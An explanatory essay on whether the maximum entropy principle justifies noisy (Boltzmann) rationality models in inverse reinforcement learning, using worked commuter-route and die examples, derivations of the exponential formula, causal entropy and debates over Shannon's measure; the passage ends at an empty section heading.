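# Does the maximum entropy principle justify noisy rationality models in reward inference?

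## What is reward inference, and why does it need a model of human error?

Reward inference is the task of using a person's behavior to work out what they want. The result is a reward function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Reward inference is also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well.

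Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires an assumption about how their wants lead to their actions. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which people sometimes choose worse options, but the worse an option is, the less often they choose it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model in reinforcement learning for choices that are partly random. One popular defence of it appeals to the maximum entropy principle, under which a reasoner who knows only a few facts should adopt the most spread-out probabilities that fit those facts. Noisy rationality would then be the least committal assumption available. Philosophers and statisticians have argued over the principle since the 1970s, and their objections bear on whether this defence works.

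### Roads, features and rewards

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) first joined the two ideas, in a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tried to infer what the drivers cared about in a route. Their study illustrates the basic terms. A state is a situation the driver can be in, here a particular stretch of road, and the Pittsburgh map had over 300,000 of them. An action is a move out of a state, such as a left turn at a junction. A path is the whole chain of states and actions in a trip. A feature is a measured property of a path, and the study used 22, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

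The reward of a path is then a weighted sum of its features. Write f for the list of feature values and θ for a list of weights, one for each feature:

reward(path) = θ·f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

A negative weight means the driver would rather avoid that feature. The features come from the map, but the weights θ are unknown, so inferring the reward means inferring θ.

Inferring a driver's reward function is more useful than copying the driver's actions because the trade-offs behind those actions, such as speed against safety, still apply when the traffic changes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that copying a driver's exact course down a highway fails because the traffic is different every time. People also find the trade-offs hard to state. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward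 function for driving well. Reward inference is now used for the same reasons on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers, compared with 22 weights in the Pittsburgh study.

Suppose a commuter can take the motorway, which takes 20 minutes and has a $4 toll, or a back road, which takes 30 minutes and is free. Her true weights are −0.2 for each minute and −0.25 for each dollar, so the motorway's reward is −4 − 1 = −5 and the back road's is −6. She prefers the motorway, and she values a minute at 80 cents.

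### What goes wrong if people never err

The simplest assumption about the commuter is that she always takes the path with the highest reward. Each observed choice then places a hard constraint on the true reward, which must score the chosen option at least as high as every option she passed over (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*). The researcher looks for weights that satisfy all of these constraints.

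Setting every weight to zero always makes the observed behaviour optimal, because all paths then score zero and any behaviour counts as optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, and the behaviour gives no ground for choosing among them. They suggested picking the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. That helps as long as the behaviour is optimal for some reward worth considering. Ziebart and colleagues object that often no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, either because the person is imperfect or because the researcher's map leaves out something that mattered to them.

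In the commuter's case, one mistake is enough to cause this. On nine mornings she takes the motorway, so ten minutes must be worth at least $4 to her. On the tenth, she is distracted and takes the back road, so ten minutes must be worth at most $4. Both constraints hold only if ten minutes is worth exactly $4, or 40 cents a minute. Her real figure is 80 cents a minute, which the constraint from the tenth morning rules out.

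On the eleventh morning she takes the motorway, misses her exit, and arrives after 35 minutes, having paid the same toll. If this trip was also optimal, she cannot mind the extra 15 minutes. She cannot enjoy them either, since on other mornings she chose the 20-minute trip, so the weight on time must be zero. Since ten minutes is worth exactly $4 to her, the weight on money must be zero too. The only reward consistent with all eleven mornings makes every trip equally good, so it cannot explain why she chose one over another.

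Economists met the same obstacle when inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust call it statistical degeneracy. People in the same observed state make different choices, which a model of perfect optimisers cannot explain. Economists respond by assuming that each person sees something the researcher does not. The commuter may have taken the back road to buy bread, in which case her choice was the best one given what she wanted and looks random only to the researcher. So "human error" in this literature covers both the person's mistakes and the observer's ignorance, and a model with a random element can represent either.

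### The formula

A probability distribution assigns each option a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. Noisy rationality replaces the claim that the commuter takes the best option with a distribution over all her options:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two options the odds depend only on the gap between their rewards:

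P(a) ÷ P(b) = exp(β × (reward of a − reward of b))

Options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by exp(β), where β is the rationality parameter. The motorway's reward is 1 unit higher for the commuter, so her odds of taking it are exp(β) to 1. The table gives the result for several values of β.

| β | P(motorway) | P(back road) | Entropy |
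|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.191 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random. As β grows, her choices approach perfect rationality, and in the limit we recover the hard constraints of the previous section. Since β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, doubling every weight and halving β changes no probability. Ziebart and colleagues therefore absorb β into θ.

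The last column gives the entropy, Shannon's measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the negative sum of each probability times its logarithm, −Σ p log p. For two options, entropy is highest at fifty-fifty and falls to zero as one of them becomes certain. It doesn't depend on which option is favoured, so a distribution that favoured the back road by 73 to 27 would have the same entropy as the one that favours the motorway.

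The formula has a path-level and an action-level version. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths, so the commuter in effect samples a complete route. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define Boltzmann rationality by applying the formula at each junction, with the reward replaced by the highest total reward attainable after taking a given turn. The two versions agree when there is only one fork in the road, but they can differ on a real map.

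Chatbot developers use the two-option case of this formula, called the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and fitting scores to those picks with the formula produces the standard reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers usually hold β fixed across all comparisons. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), this amounts to treating every departure from the true scores as uniform random noise.

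### From choices back to a reward

The formula gives the probability of a choice for a given reward, and reward inference has to work backwards from the choice to the reward. Suppose the researcher considers only two hypotheses about the commuter. On the hurried hypothesis, she has the weights given above. On the thrifty hypothesis, her weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, which makes the motorway worth −4 and the back road −3.

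The prior is the researcher's probability distribution over the hypotheses before seeing any behaviour. In this example, it gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis is true. With β = 1, after a morning on the motorway, the likelihood is 0.731 for the hypothesis that she is hurried and 0.269 for the hypothesis that she is thrifty. Conditioning, or Bayesian updating, means replacing each probability with the probability given an observed event. To do this, the researcher multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one morning on the motorway, the researcher's probability that she is hurried rises from 0.5 to 0.731.

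In the first ten mornings, she takes the motorway nine times and the back road once. If the mornings are independent, each motorway trip multiplies the odds in favour of the hurried hypothesis by e, and the back-road trip divides them by e. The final odds are e⁸ to 1, or about 2,981 to 1, so her one lapse weakens the evidence but doesn't change the conclusion. Under perfect rationality, a hurried driver never takes the back road and a thrifty one never takes the motorway, so both hypotheses would have likelihood zero and the posterior would be undefined. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give this as a main attraction of modelling suboptimal actions as random mistakes, because any set of demonstrations is then possible, even if it isn't optimal for any reward of interest.

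The drawback is that the result depends on β. If the researcher had assumed β = 0.1, the same ten mornings would have produced odds of only 2.2 to 1, and a probability of 0.69 that she is hurried. Many methods skip the prior and report the weights with the highest likelihood, but they depend on the noise model just as much. The assumption about error, as well as the choice itself, determines how much anyone learns from a choice and sometimes what they learn.

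### Three things "justified" can mean

So the model of error needs a justification, but people may want quite different kinds. Later sections test whether noisy rationality can be justified in three of these ways.

A psychologist will probably want to know whether the model is true of people, that is, whether the odds of a choice rise exponentially with the gap in reward and whether the remaining errors are random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think it isn't, because people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. Experiments can in principle settle this factual dispute.

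The maximum entropy defence, in its usual form, concerns what an observer should believe. Ziebart and colleagues look for a distribution that matches the average features of the observed trips while being "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires", and they arrive at the noisy rationality formula. On this reading, the formula describes the right state of belief for someone who knows the averages and little else. It could be right even if every driver in Pittsburgh always followed a fixed private rule, so a researcher who accepts it still needs a further argument before concluding anything about how drivers make decisions.

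An engineer may care about neither and ask only whether the model predicts behaviour well, and on that question the Pittsburgh results are encouraging. On trips held back from training, the most probable path under the model of Ziebart and colleagues shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. (The action-level version of noisy rationality reached 77.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the path-level rule.) But prediction is a weaker test of an inferred reward than it looks. Abbeel and Ng proved that their program would perform about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, though they said it need not recover the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate accept a wrong reward if it helps to imitate a person, but not if the aim is to learn what the person wants. Suppose the commuter wrongly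 believes that the motorway is free and takes it every morning. A well-fitted model predicts that she will, but anyone who infers her preferences from the model's weights concludes that she hardly minds paying tolls.

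## How is noisy rationality derived from maximum entropy?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes set out the maximum entropy principle in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, with gases in mind. A physicist can measure the average energy of the molecules in a gas but cannot observe the state of each molecule, and still needs a probability for every possible state. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the known averages. He described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

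### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the principle with a die. Someone throws it many times and reports only that the average is 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5, so this one favours high numbers. But infinitely many distributions average 4.5, and the table lists four of them.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 6 | .300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .700 | 0.611 |
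| Only 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .500 | .500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Straight line | .024 | .081 | .138 | .195 | .252 | .310 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 | 1.614 |

The first row implies that the four middle faces never come up, and the second implies that only two of them do. The reported average supports neither claim. The third row's entropy is slightly below the last row's, even though its probabilities rise in a harmless-looking straight line. No distribution with this average has an entropy closer to a fair die's 1.792 than the last row does.

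Each probability in the last row is about 1.45 times the one before it. Noisy rationality has the same pattern, with reward in place of the number on the face.

### Where the exponential comes from

Moving a little probability around shows why the ratio has to be constant. Take a tiny amount δ from face 2 and give it to face 1, then take another δ from face 2 and give it to face 3. The average stays at 4.5, because one move lowers it by exactly as much as the other raises it. Entropy changes by

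δ × (2 log p₂ − log p₁ − log p₃)

If this is positive, the new distribution has higher entropy and the same average. If it is negative, the reverse move raises entropy. At the maximum it must therefore be zero, so p₂ ÷ p₁ = p₃ ÷ p₂. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces.

Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints, give the general result. Write xᵢ for the number attached to option i and m for the required average. The technique adds each constraint to the entropy, with an unknown multiplier in front:

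L = −Σ p log p + λ(Σ p x − m) + μ(Σ p − 1)

The second term is zero when the average is right, and the third is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, L is flat, so its slope with respect to each probability is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + λxᵢ + μ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(λxᵢ)

The first factor is the same for every option, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a total does the same job:

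pᵢ = exp(λxᵢ) ÷ Z, where Z = exp(λx₁) + exp(λx₂) + …

The required average determines the one remaining unknown, λ. For the die, λ is 0.371, and exp(0.371) is the ratio of 1.45. Entropy has a single maximum under constraints of this kind, so this distribution is the only one that maximizes it. If we know several averages, each has its own multiplier, and the exponent becomes a sum of the averaged quantities weighted by their multipliers.

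The exponential comes from the logarithm in Shannon's formula. Measuring spread by the sum of the squared probabilities, and minimising that sum, would give the straight-line row of the table instead. So the derivation needs a reason to prefer Shannon's measure, as well as a reason to maximise anything at all.

### Derivation A: matching the features of observed trips

To get from dice to drivers, Ziebart and colleagues put paths in place of faces and features in place of the numbers on them. They then require the model's average features to equal the observed ones:

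Σ P(path) × f(path) = average of f over the observed trips

A constraint rule turns data into a constraint. The usual rule sets an expected value equal to an observed average. Critics dispute this step, but Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee depends on it. If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, her average reward depends only on her weights and her average features, so a model that matches those averages earns the same average reward, whatever her weights are.

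Many distributions can match the same features. Suppose another commuter has three routes to work, which take 10, 20 and 40 minutes. Over ten mornings she takes them 6, 3 and 1 times, so her average trip is 16 minutes. Trip length is the only feature. Once we choose the 40-minute route's share, the 16-minute average determines the other two, so we can arrange all the candidate distributions in a line.

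| 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .400 | .600 | 0 | 0.673 |
| .500 | .450 | .050 | 0.856 |
| .588 | .319 | .094 | 0.899 |
| .600 | .300 | .100 | 0.898 |
| .700 | .150 | .150 | 0.819 |
| .800 | 0 | .200 | 0.500 |

Entropy peaks in the third row, at probabilities of about .59, .32 and .09. By the Lagrange argument these have the form

P(path) = exp(θ·f) ÷ Z

with θ ≈ −0.061 per minute. This is the path-level version of noisy rationality, with β absorbed into θ. Ziebart and colleagues read the multipliers θ as the driver's reward weights. On that reading a minute of travel costs the commuter 0.061 units of reward, and the three routes are worth about −0.6, −1.2 and −2.4 to her.

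The method uses only her average travel time, not the actual frequencies in the fourth row of the table. A driver who took the 10-minute route eight times and the 40-minute route twice would also average 16 minutes. She would therefore get the same θ, and the model would give her a 32% chance of taking the 20-minute route, which she had never used.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Many programmers who fit noisy rationality to data never think about entropy. They assume the exponential formula at the outset and look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this leads to the same weights, and the reason takes two lines. Under the formula, the average log-probability of the observed trips is

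θ·(observed average features) − log Z

and its slope with respect to θ is

observed average features − average features under the model

The likelihood peaks where the slope is zero, which is where the two averages match. That is the constraint of derivation A.

The slope can also be used to find θ. With θ = 0, the three routes are equally likely and the model's average trip is 23.3 minutes. That is too long, so θ has to fall. At θ = −0.1 the average is 13.6 minutes, which is too short, and at −0.05 it is 17.0. The search ends at −0.061, where the model's average is 16 minutes.

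The match holds only within the exponential family, the set of distributions that have this form. If every distribution were allowed, the one with the highest likelihood would copy the frequencies .6, .3 and .1. Maximum entropy gives a reason to use the exponential family, and either method then picks the member that fits. A researcher who starts with the likelihood gets the same numbers but has assumed the exponential form, which the entropy argument was supposed to justify.

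The equivalence also depends on the reward being a weighted sum of fixed features. Without fixed features, there are no averages to match, so derivation A cannot be used. The likelihood method can still be used when a neural network computes the reward, and large systems use it this way. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work in practice.

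### Derivation B: fixing how far people fall short

Jeon and colleagues reach the formula from a different constraint. They take the reward of each option as given and suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average amount ε:

expected reward = reward of the best option − ε

Among all the distributions that satisfy this, they choose the one with the highest entropy. The algebra is the same as for the die, with reward as the number on each face, and the solution is

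P(option) = exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The rationality parameter β is now the multiplier, and ε determines it. The commuter's back road is worth 1 unit less than the motorway, so her average shortfall, ε, is the share of mornings she takes the back road. A shortfall of 0.269 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.1 gives β = 2.2. At 0.5 she chooses at random and β is zero. Above 0.5 she takes the worse road more often than not, and β is negative. In general, β falls as ε rises, from infinity for a perfect chooser to minus infinity for someone who always picks the worst option.

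With a reward of −1 per minute and an average shortfall of 6 minutes from the fastest route, derivation B gives β = 0.061 and the same probabilities for the three routes (.59, .32 and .09). Both derivations solve the same equation but differ in which part of it is called the reward. In A, the researcher measures the features and the multiplier becomes the reward, whereas in B the reward is specified at the start and the multiplier measures how carefully the person chooses.

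Jeon and colleagues present the constraint as a version of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough, and conclude that satisficing and noisy rationality are equivalent. That conclusion seems too strong, because Simon's chooser rejects any option below a threshold, while derivation B requires only the average to meet the threshold and gives even the worst option some probability.

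Derivation B also yields a separate β for each set of options, because the β that produces a given average shortfall ε depends on the options' values. Suppose the commuter's average shortfall is always 0.269. When the roads differ by 1 unit, β is 1. When they differ by 3 units, β is about 0.77. When they differ by only 0.3 units, a shortfall of 0.269 means taking the worse road nine times in ten, and β is about −7, which is implausible. Researchers usually hold β fixed and let the shortfall vary. This is more psychologically plausible, but it assumes a constant β rather than deriving it from a known shortfall.

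### When outcomes are partly random

So far we have assumed that drivers can choose their path. That was a fair simplification in Pittsburgh, because a car that turns left ends up on the road to the left. But in many problems an action has several possible results, and the person chooses before learning which one will occur.

Suppose a driver can choose between a road that always takes 20 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed. The bridge is equally likely to be clear or jammed, so the average trip over it takes 35 minutes. Let her weight on travel time be −0.1 per minute, so that the road is worth −2, a clear bridge −1 and a jammed bridge −6.

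In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues first suppose that every random outcome is settled in advance. They apply the path formula to each possible set of outcomes and average the results. Under the formula, the driver takes the bridge with probability .73 when it is clear and .02 when it is jammed, for an average of about .37. But this treats the driver as if she knew the state of the bridge before leaving home.

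The average is also too expensive to compute for a large problem, so they adopt an approximation, on the assumptions that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same in every world:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f) × probability of the random outcomes along the path

| Path | Reward | Chance of outcome | exp(reward) × chance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, 20 min | −2 | 1 | 0.1353 | .422 |
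| Bridge clear, 10 min | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1839 | .574 |
| Bridge jammed, 60 min | −6 | 0.5 | 0.0012 | .004 |

Now the driver takes the bridge on 58% of mornings, even though it is much slower on average. In the table, the bridge is also clear on 99% of the mornings she takes it, but the true figure is 50%. The formula describes a driver who can choose whether the bridge is clear, just as she chooses which road to take.

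Gleave and Toyer explain the mechanism by moving the chance inside the exponential, which gives exp(reward + log chance). A lucky outcome therefore lowers the exponent only by the size of its log probability. For the driver, a clear bridge adds log 0.5, or −0.69, to the exponent, while a jam gives her 5 units less reward than a clear run. The penalty for relying on luck is thus much smaller than the reward gained by avoiding a jam. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on the related problem of planning, traces the same behaviour to an agent that assumes it has some influence over the outcomes.

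The error carries over to the inferred reward. A cautious driver might use this bridge on 18% of mornings. Under the 2008 approximation, no weight on minutes, positive or negative, brings the predicted share below 45%. The researcher would have to misread the driver's dislike of delay or invent another feature to explain why she avoids the bridge.

In a follow-up, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, acknowledged that their first treatment was approximate and proposed measuring entropy relative to an "uncontrolled" distribution, the one that the random outcomes alone would produce. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar idea into a short proof. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. Snoswell and colleagues let q(path)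 be the product of the chances along a path and look for the distribution closest to q that matches the observed features. The Lagrange steps go through as before, with log p − log q where log p used to be, and the answer is

P(path) = q(path) × exp(reward) ÷ Z

This is the 2008 approximation, now derived exactly rather than by what Snoswell and colleagues call a heuristic argument. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the required averages, and in their experiments an exact algorithm learned better rewards. But minimising relative entropy doesn't make the formula a good description of a driver. The minimisation can change any probability to match the features, including the chance that the bridge is clear, so the model still treats the driver as if she could choose whether it is clear.

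### Causal entropy

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, his doctoral thesis, repaired the derivation by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of a whole path has two parts:

entropy of paths = entropy of the random outcomes + entropy of the person's choices

The first part affects the answer even though it has nothing to do with what the driver wants. Suppose we know nothing about her and maximise the entropy of paths without any constraint. Each of the three paths gets a probability of one third, so she takes the bridge two times in three, only because the bridge can turn out in two ways. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, calls the extra term "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws the model towards the most random parts of the environment.

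Causal entropy is the second part alone. At each step it takes the entropy of the person's next action given what she has seen and done up to that point, and then it adds up the steps:

causal entropy = Σ over steps of H(action now | states so far, earlier actions)

Here H is entropy and the bar means "given". Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, stress that the condition leaves out later states. A state the driver has not yet reached cannot influence what she does now. Maximising causal entropy without other constraints gives her a probability of one half of taking the bridge, as it should if we know nothing about her.

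To infer a reward, they maximise causal entropy subject to the usual match between average features, while holding the chances of the random outcomes at their true values. The multipliers θ appear as before, but the solution is now a rule for each step:

Q(state, action) = θ·f + average of V over the states that may follow

V(state) = log Σ exp(Q), summing over the actions available there

P(action) = exp(Q − V)

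Q is the score of an action and V is the score of a state. The calculation starts at the end of the trip and works backwards. For the driver, Q is −2 for the road and −3.5 for the bridge, which is the plain average of −1 and −6. The odds that she takes the bridge are therefore exp(−1.5) to 1, or a probability of 18%. If we instead observe that she takes the bridge on 18% of mornings, we can use the same calculation to solve for her weight of −0.1 per minute.

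When every action has a certain result, the scores cancel along a path. The V of each new state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

log P(path) = total reward of the path − V(start)

This is the 2008 formula, so causal entropy does not change derivation A for problems without randomness. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of reward inference. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) extends it to large populations, where each person's results depend on what the whole population is doing, and the solution is again an exponential.

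The step-by-step rule resembles the action-level version of noisy rationality, which scores what follows a turn by the best attainable total. The step-by-step rule instead uses V, a "soft" maximum that is larger when more good options remain. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The step-by-step rule adds log 2 to the score of the shared turn because two good routes follow it, so each route has a probability of one third. The action-level version scores both first turns equally, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

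Derivation A therefore does not justify the action-level version. Derivation B can justify it if we treat the turns at a junction as the options and the best total attainable after each turn as its reward, a variant that Jeon and colleagues mention. But the researcher then needs a separate shortfall for every junction, or a reason to think that one β works for all of them.

### Calling a multiplier a reward

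The commuter's multiplier of −0.061 per minute comes from the same equation as the die's multiplier of 0.371 per spot. Each measures how steeply the probabilities have to tilt to produce the known average. No one would take the die's multiplier as evidence that it prefers sixes. To call the commuter's multiplier a reward, we need a further premise that maximum entropy doesn't supply, namely that the tilt exists because she dislikes spending time on the road and that its steepness measures how much.

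Suppose that on the same ten mornings the commuter always took the fastest open route. All three routes were open on six mornings, the 10-minute route was closed on three, and only the 40-minute route was open on one. She never made a mistake, and she might be willing to pay a great deal to save a single minute. A researcher who doesn't know about the closures sees the counts 6, 3 and 1 and still gets −0.061 per minute. That figure may be a perfectly reasonable summary of what the researcher should expect the next morning, but it is wrong as a measure of how much she minds delay.

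Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the method, are fairly careful about this. In the causal entropy paper, they say that utilities in their framework should be read as "potentials" for inferring a distribution over decisions. Gleave and Toyer write that we are "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting the multipliers as reward weights, by analogy with optimal planning. If we replace the soft maximum in the causal rule with an ordinary maximum, we get the standard equations for optimal planning, with θ·f as the reward. This shows that θ·f can serve as a reward in a planning program, but it is weaker evidence that θ·f is the reward the person had.

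The performance guarantee doesn't show that the inferred weights match the demonstrator's either, because it holds whatever the demonstrator's weights are. Ziebart and colleagues tested this kind of performance on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to an optimal controller to generate five imperfect attempts at hovering, then inferred a cost function from these attempts and built a new controller to minimise it. Judged by the original cost function, the new controller did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better, while a rival method that assumed optimal behaviour did poorly. But random noise around an optimal plan is close to what the model assumes, and the test measured how well the controller flew, not whether the inferred costs were the original ones.

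The method produces a maximum entropy distribution over the paths the driver might take, but only a single list of weights for her reward. Some descriptions blur this distinction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the method as a search for a maximum entropy distribution over reward functions, although the derivation that follows maximises the entropy of trajectories. Snoswell and colleagues similarly speak of finding the most non-committal reward. A researcher who wanted to represent uncertainty about what the driver values would need a distribution over θ, as in the Bayesian calculation with the hurried and thrifty hypotheses, and would have to justify the choice of prior over rewards.

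Derivation B avoids the relabelling because it takes the reward as an input, but it needs the missing premise earlier. Its constraint refers to the person's own reward and to her average shortfall from the best reward she could have obtained, and someone trying to infer that reward has observed neither.

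## Why should anyone maximise entropy?

Both derivations start by maximising Shannon's entropy, and Jaynes's remark that the result is noncommittal gives little reason to do so. Defenders of the principle have since offered better reasons. Some argue that every other rule leads to inconsistent conclusions. Others argue from the number of ways a set of observations could have come about, or show that a forecaster who maximises entropy does best in the worst case. These arguments are all about how an observer should reason, so we also need to ask what each would imply about the demonstrator.

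### Consistency

Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, starts from the physicist John Skilling's answer to why we should maximise anything. Many distributions fit the known facts, so a reasoner has to rank them. If her ranking never goes in circles, she can give each distribution a score, and choosing the best one means maximising the score. "Entropy" is just a name for the score, and we still have to decide which score to use.

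In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson approached that question by listing requirements for the rule itself, without first deciding what entropy measures. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, give five, which in plain words are:

- The rule gives a single answer.
- Renaming the options changes nothing except the names.
- Information about one group of options leaves the odds within another group alone. If the researcher learns something about toll roads only, the odds between two free roads stay the same.
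- If two systems are independent, it doesn't matter whether the researcher analyses them separately or together.
- Without any information, all options are equally likely.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only Shannon's entropy meets these requirements. If they were right, anyone who wants a consistent rule and knows only some averages must choose a distribution of exponential form.

The dispute is about the fourth requirement. Suppose the researcher knows that the commuter takes the motorway on 90% of mornings, and that she drinks coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the rest. He has no information about whether her route and her drink are connected. The table compares Shannon's entropy with the rule that minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which gave the straight-line row for the die.

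| Morning | Shannon's entropy | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, coffee | .72 | .70 |
| Motorway, tea | .18 | .20 |
| Back road, coffee | .08 | .10 |
| Back road, tea | .02 | 0 |

Maximising Shannon's entropy means multiplying the separate probabilities of her drink and her route, so her drink gives no clue to her route. Under the other rule, anyone who sees her with a cup of tea can be certain that she took the motorway, although the data contain no evidence of such a link.

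Shore and Johnson's proof excludes the second column, but the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argued that their stated requirements don't. His 1995 paper, *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, found that the uniqueness proofs were flawed or relied on unreasonably strong assumptions. Jizba and Korbel explain that the requirement concerns independent systems, whereas the proof applies it to systems about which we merely have separate information. If the researcher knows that drink and route are independent, he can add this as a constraint. The sum-of-squares rule then gives the same answers whether he treats them separately or together, so it meets the requirement.

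Without the extra assumption, the requirements allow a whole family of rules. Each one maximises

U(p) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1, the rule becomes Shannon's, and q = 2 gives the sum of squares. The family also includes the rules based on two well-known alternatives to Shannon's entropy, named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis. For the commuter with three routes and an average trip of 16 minutes, three members of the family give these probabilities:

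| q | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .611 | .283 | .106 |
| 1 | .588 | .319 | .094 |
| 2 | .543 | .386 | .071 |

The differences are small here, but they matter for very bad options. Suppose there is also a 60-minute route and the average is still 16 minutes. Shannon's rule gives this route a probability of about 2%, while the rule with q = 2 gives it zero. If she took it even once, the q = 2 model would rule out the reward that produced these probabilities, just as a single mistake did under perfect rationality. So the choice of q is partly an assumption about how badly people can err.

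Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, accept that consistency leaves the parameter q open, but they deny that we can set it case by case. If the researcher used one q for routes and another for drinks, no single q would reproduce both answers when he analysed the two problems together. They conclude that every problem must use the same q. They look to physics for its value, where the value that gives Shannon entropy has worked for systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

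Demanding one universal value is reasonable if we want a single rule for all inference, but nobody has shown that we need such a rule. The appeal to physics makes the case for exponentials in driver behaviour depend on how gases behave. Jizba and Korbel also dispute the claim within physics. They show that, for a pair of quantum particles, maximising Shannon's entropy can predict entanglement, a kind of correlation, even when an unentangled state fits the same data.

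Caticha's later argument is stronger because it claims less. He presents his independence criterion as a design choice and says that it "is not a consistency requirement". Under this criterion, if we start out treating two things as unrelated and learn nothing that connects them, we should keep treating them as unrelated, at the risk of being wrong. The coffee example shows the appeal of this default. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) criticises one rival measure on similar grounds.

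Researchers who prefer the wider family have to say which member to use. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) base the choice on how the number of possible states grows with the size of the system. They argue that Shannon's entropy suits systems where this number grows exponentially. A commuter who chooses freely between two roads has 1,024 possible sequences over ten mornings. If she switches roads at most once, she has only 20, and the number grows in proportion to the number of mornings. By this criterion, Shannon's entropy is the wrong measure for her. A defender of Shannon's entropy could answer that the researcher should keep it and exclude the impossible sequences.

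In *Learn your entropy from informative data*, Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023) propose estimating q from the data. They also require that q cannot be inferred from a uniform distribution, which carries no information. Of the measures they consider, only Rényi's meets this requirement, and q can then be fitted by maximum likelihood. The exponential would then be one of many hypotheses to test against the commuter's trips. That seems a sensible way to study drivers, but it abandons the idea that we should assume the exponential before studying them.

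Even a proof that only Shannon's entropy met every requirement would be about the researcher's rule for revising beliefs, not the commuter's behaviour. A researcher can follow a consistent rule and still be wrong about the commuter every morning, and Caticha says that his criteria don't guarantee correct inferences.

### Counting the ways

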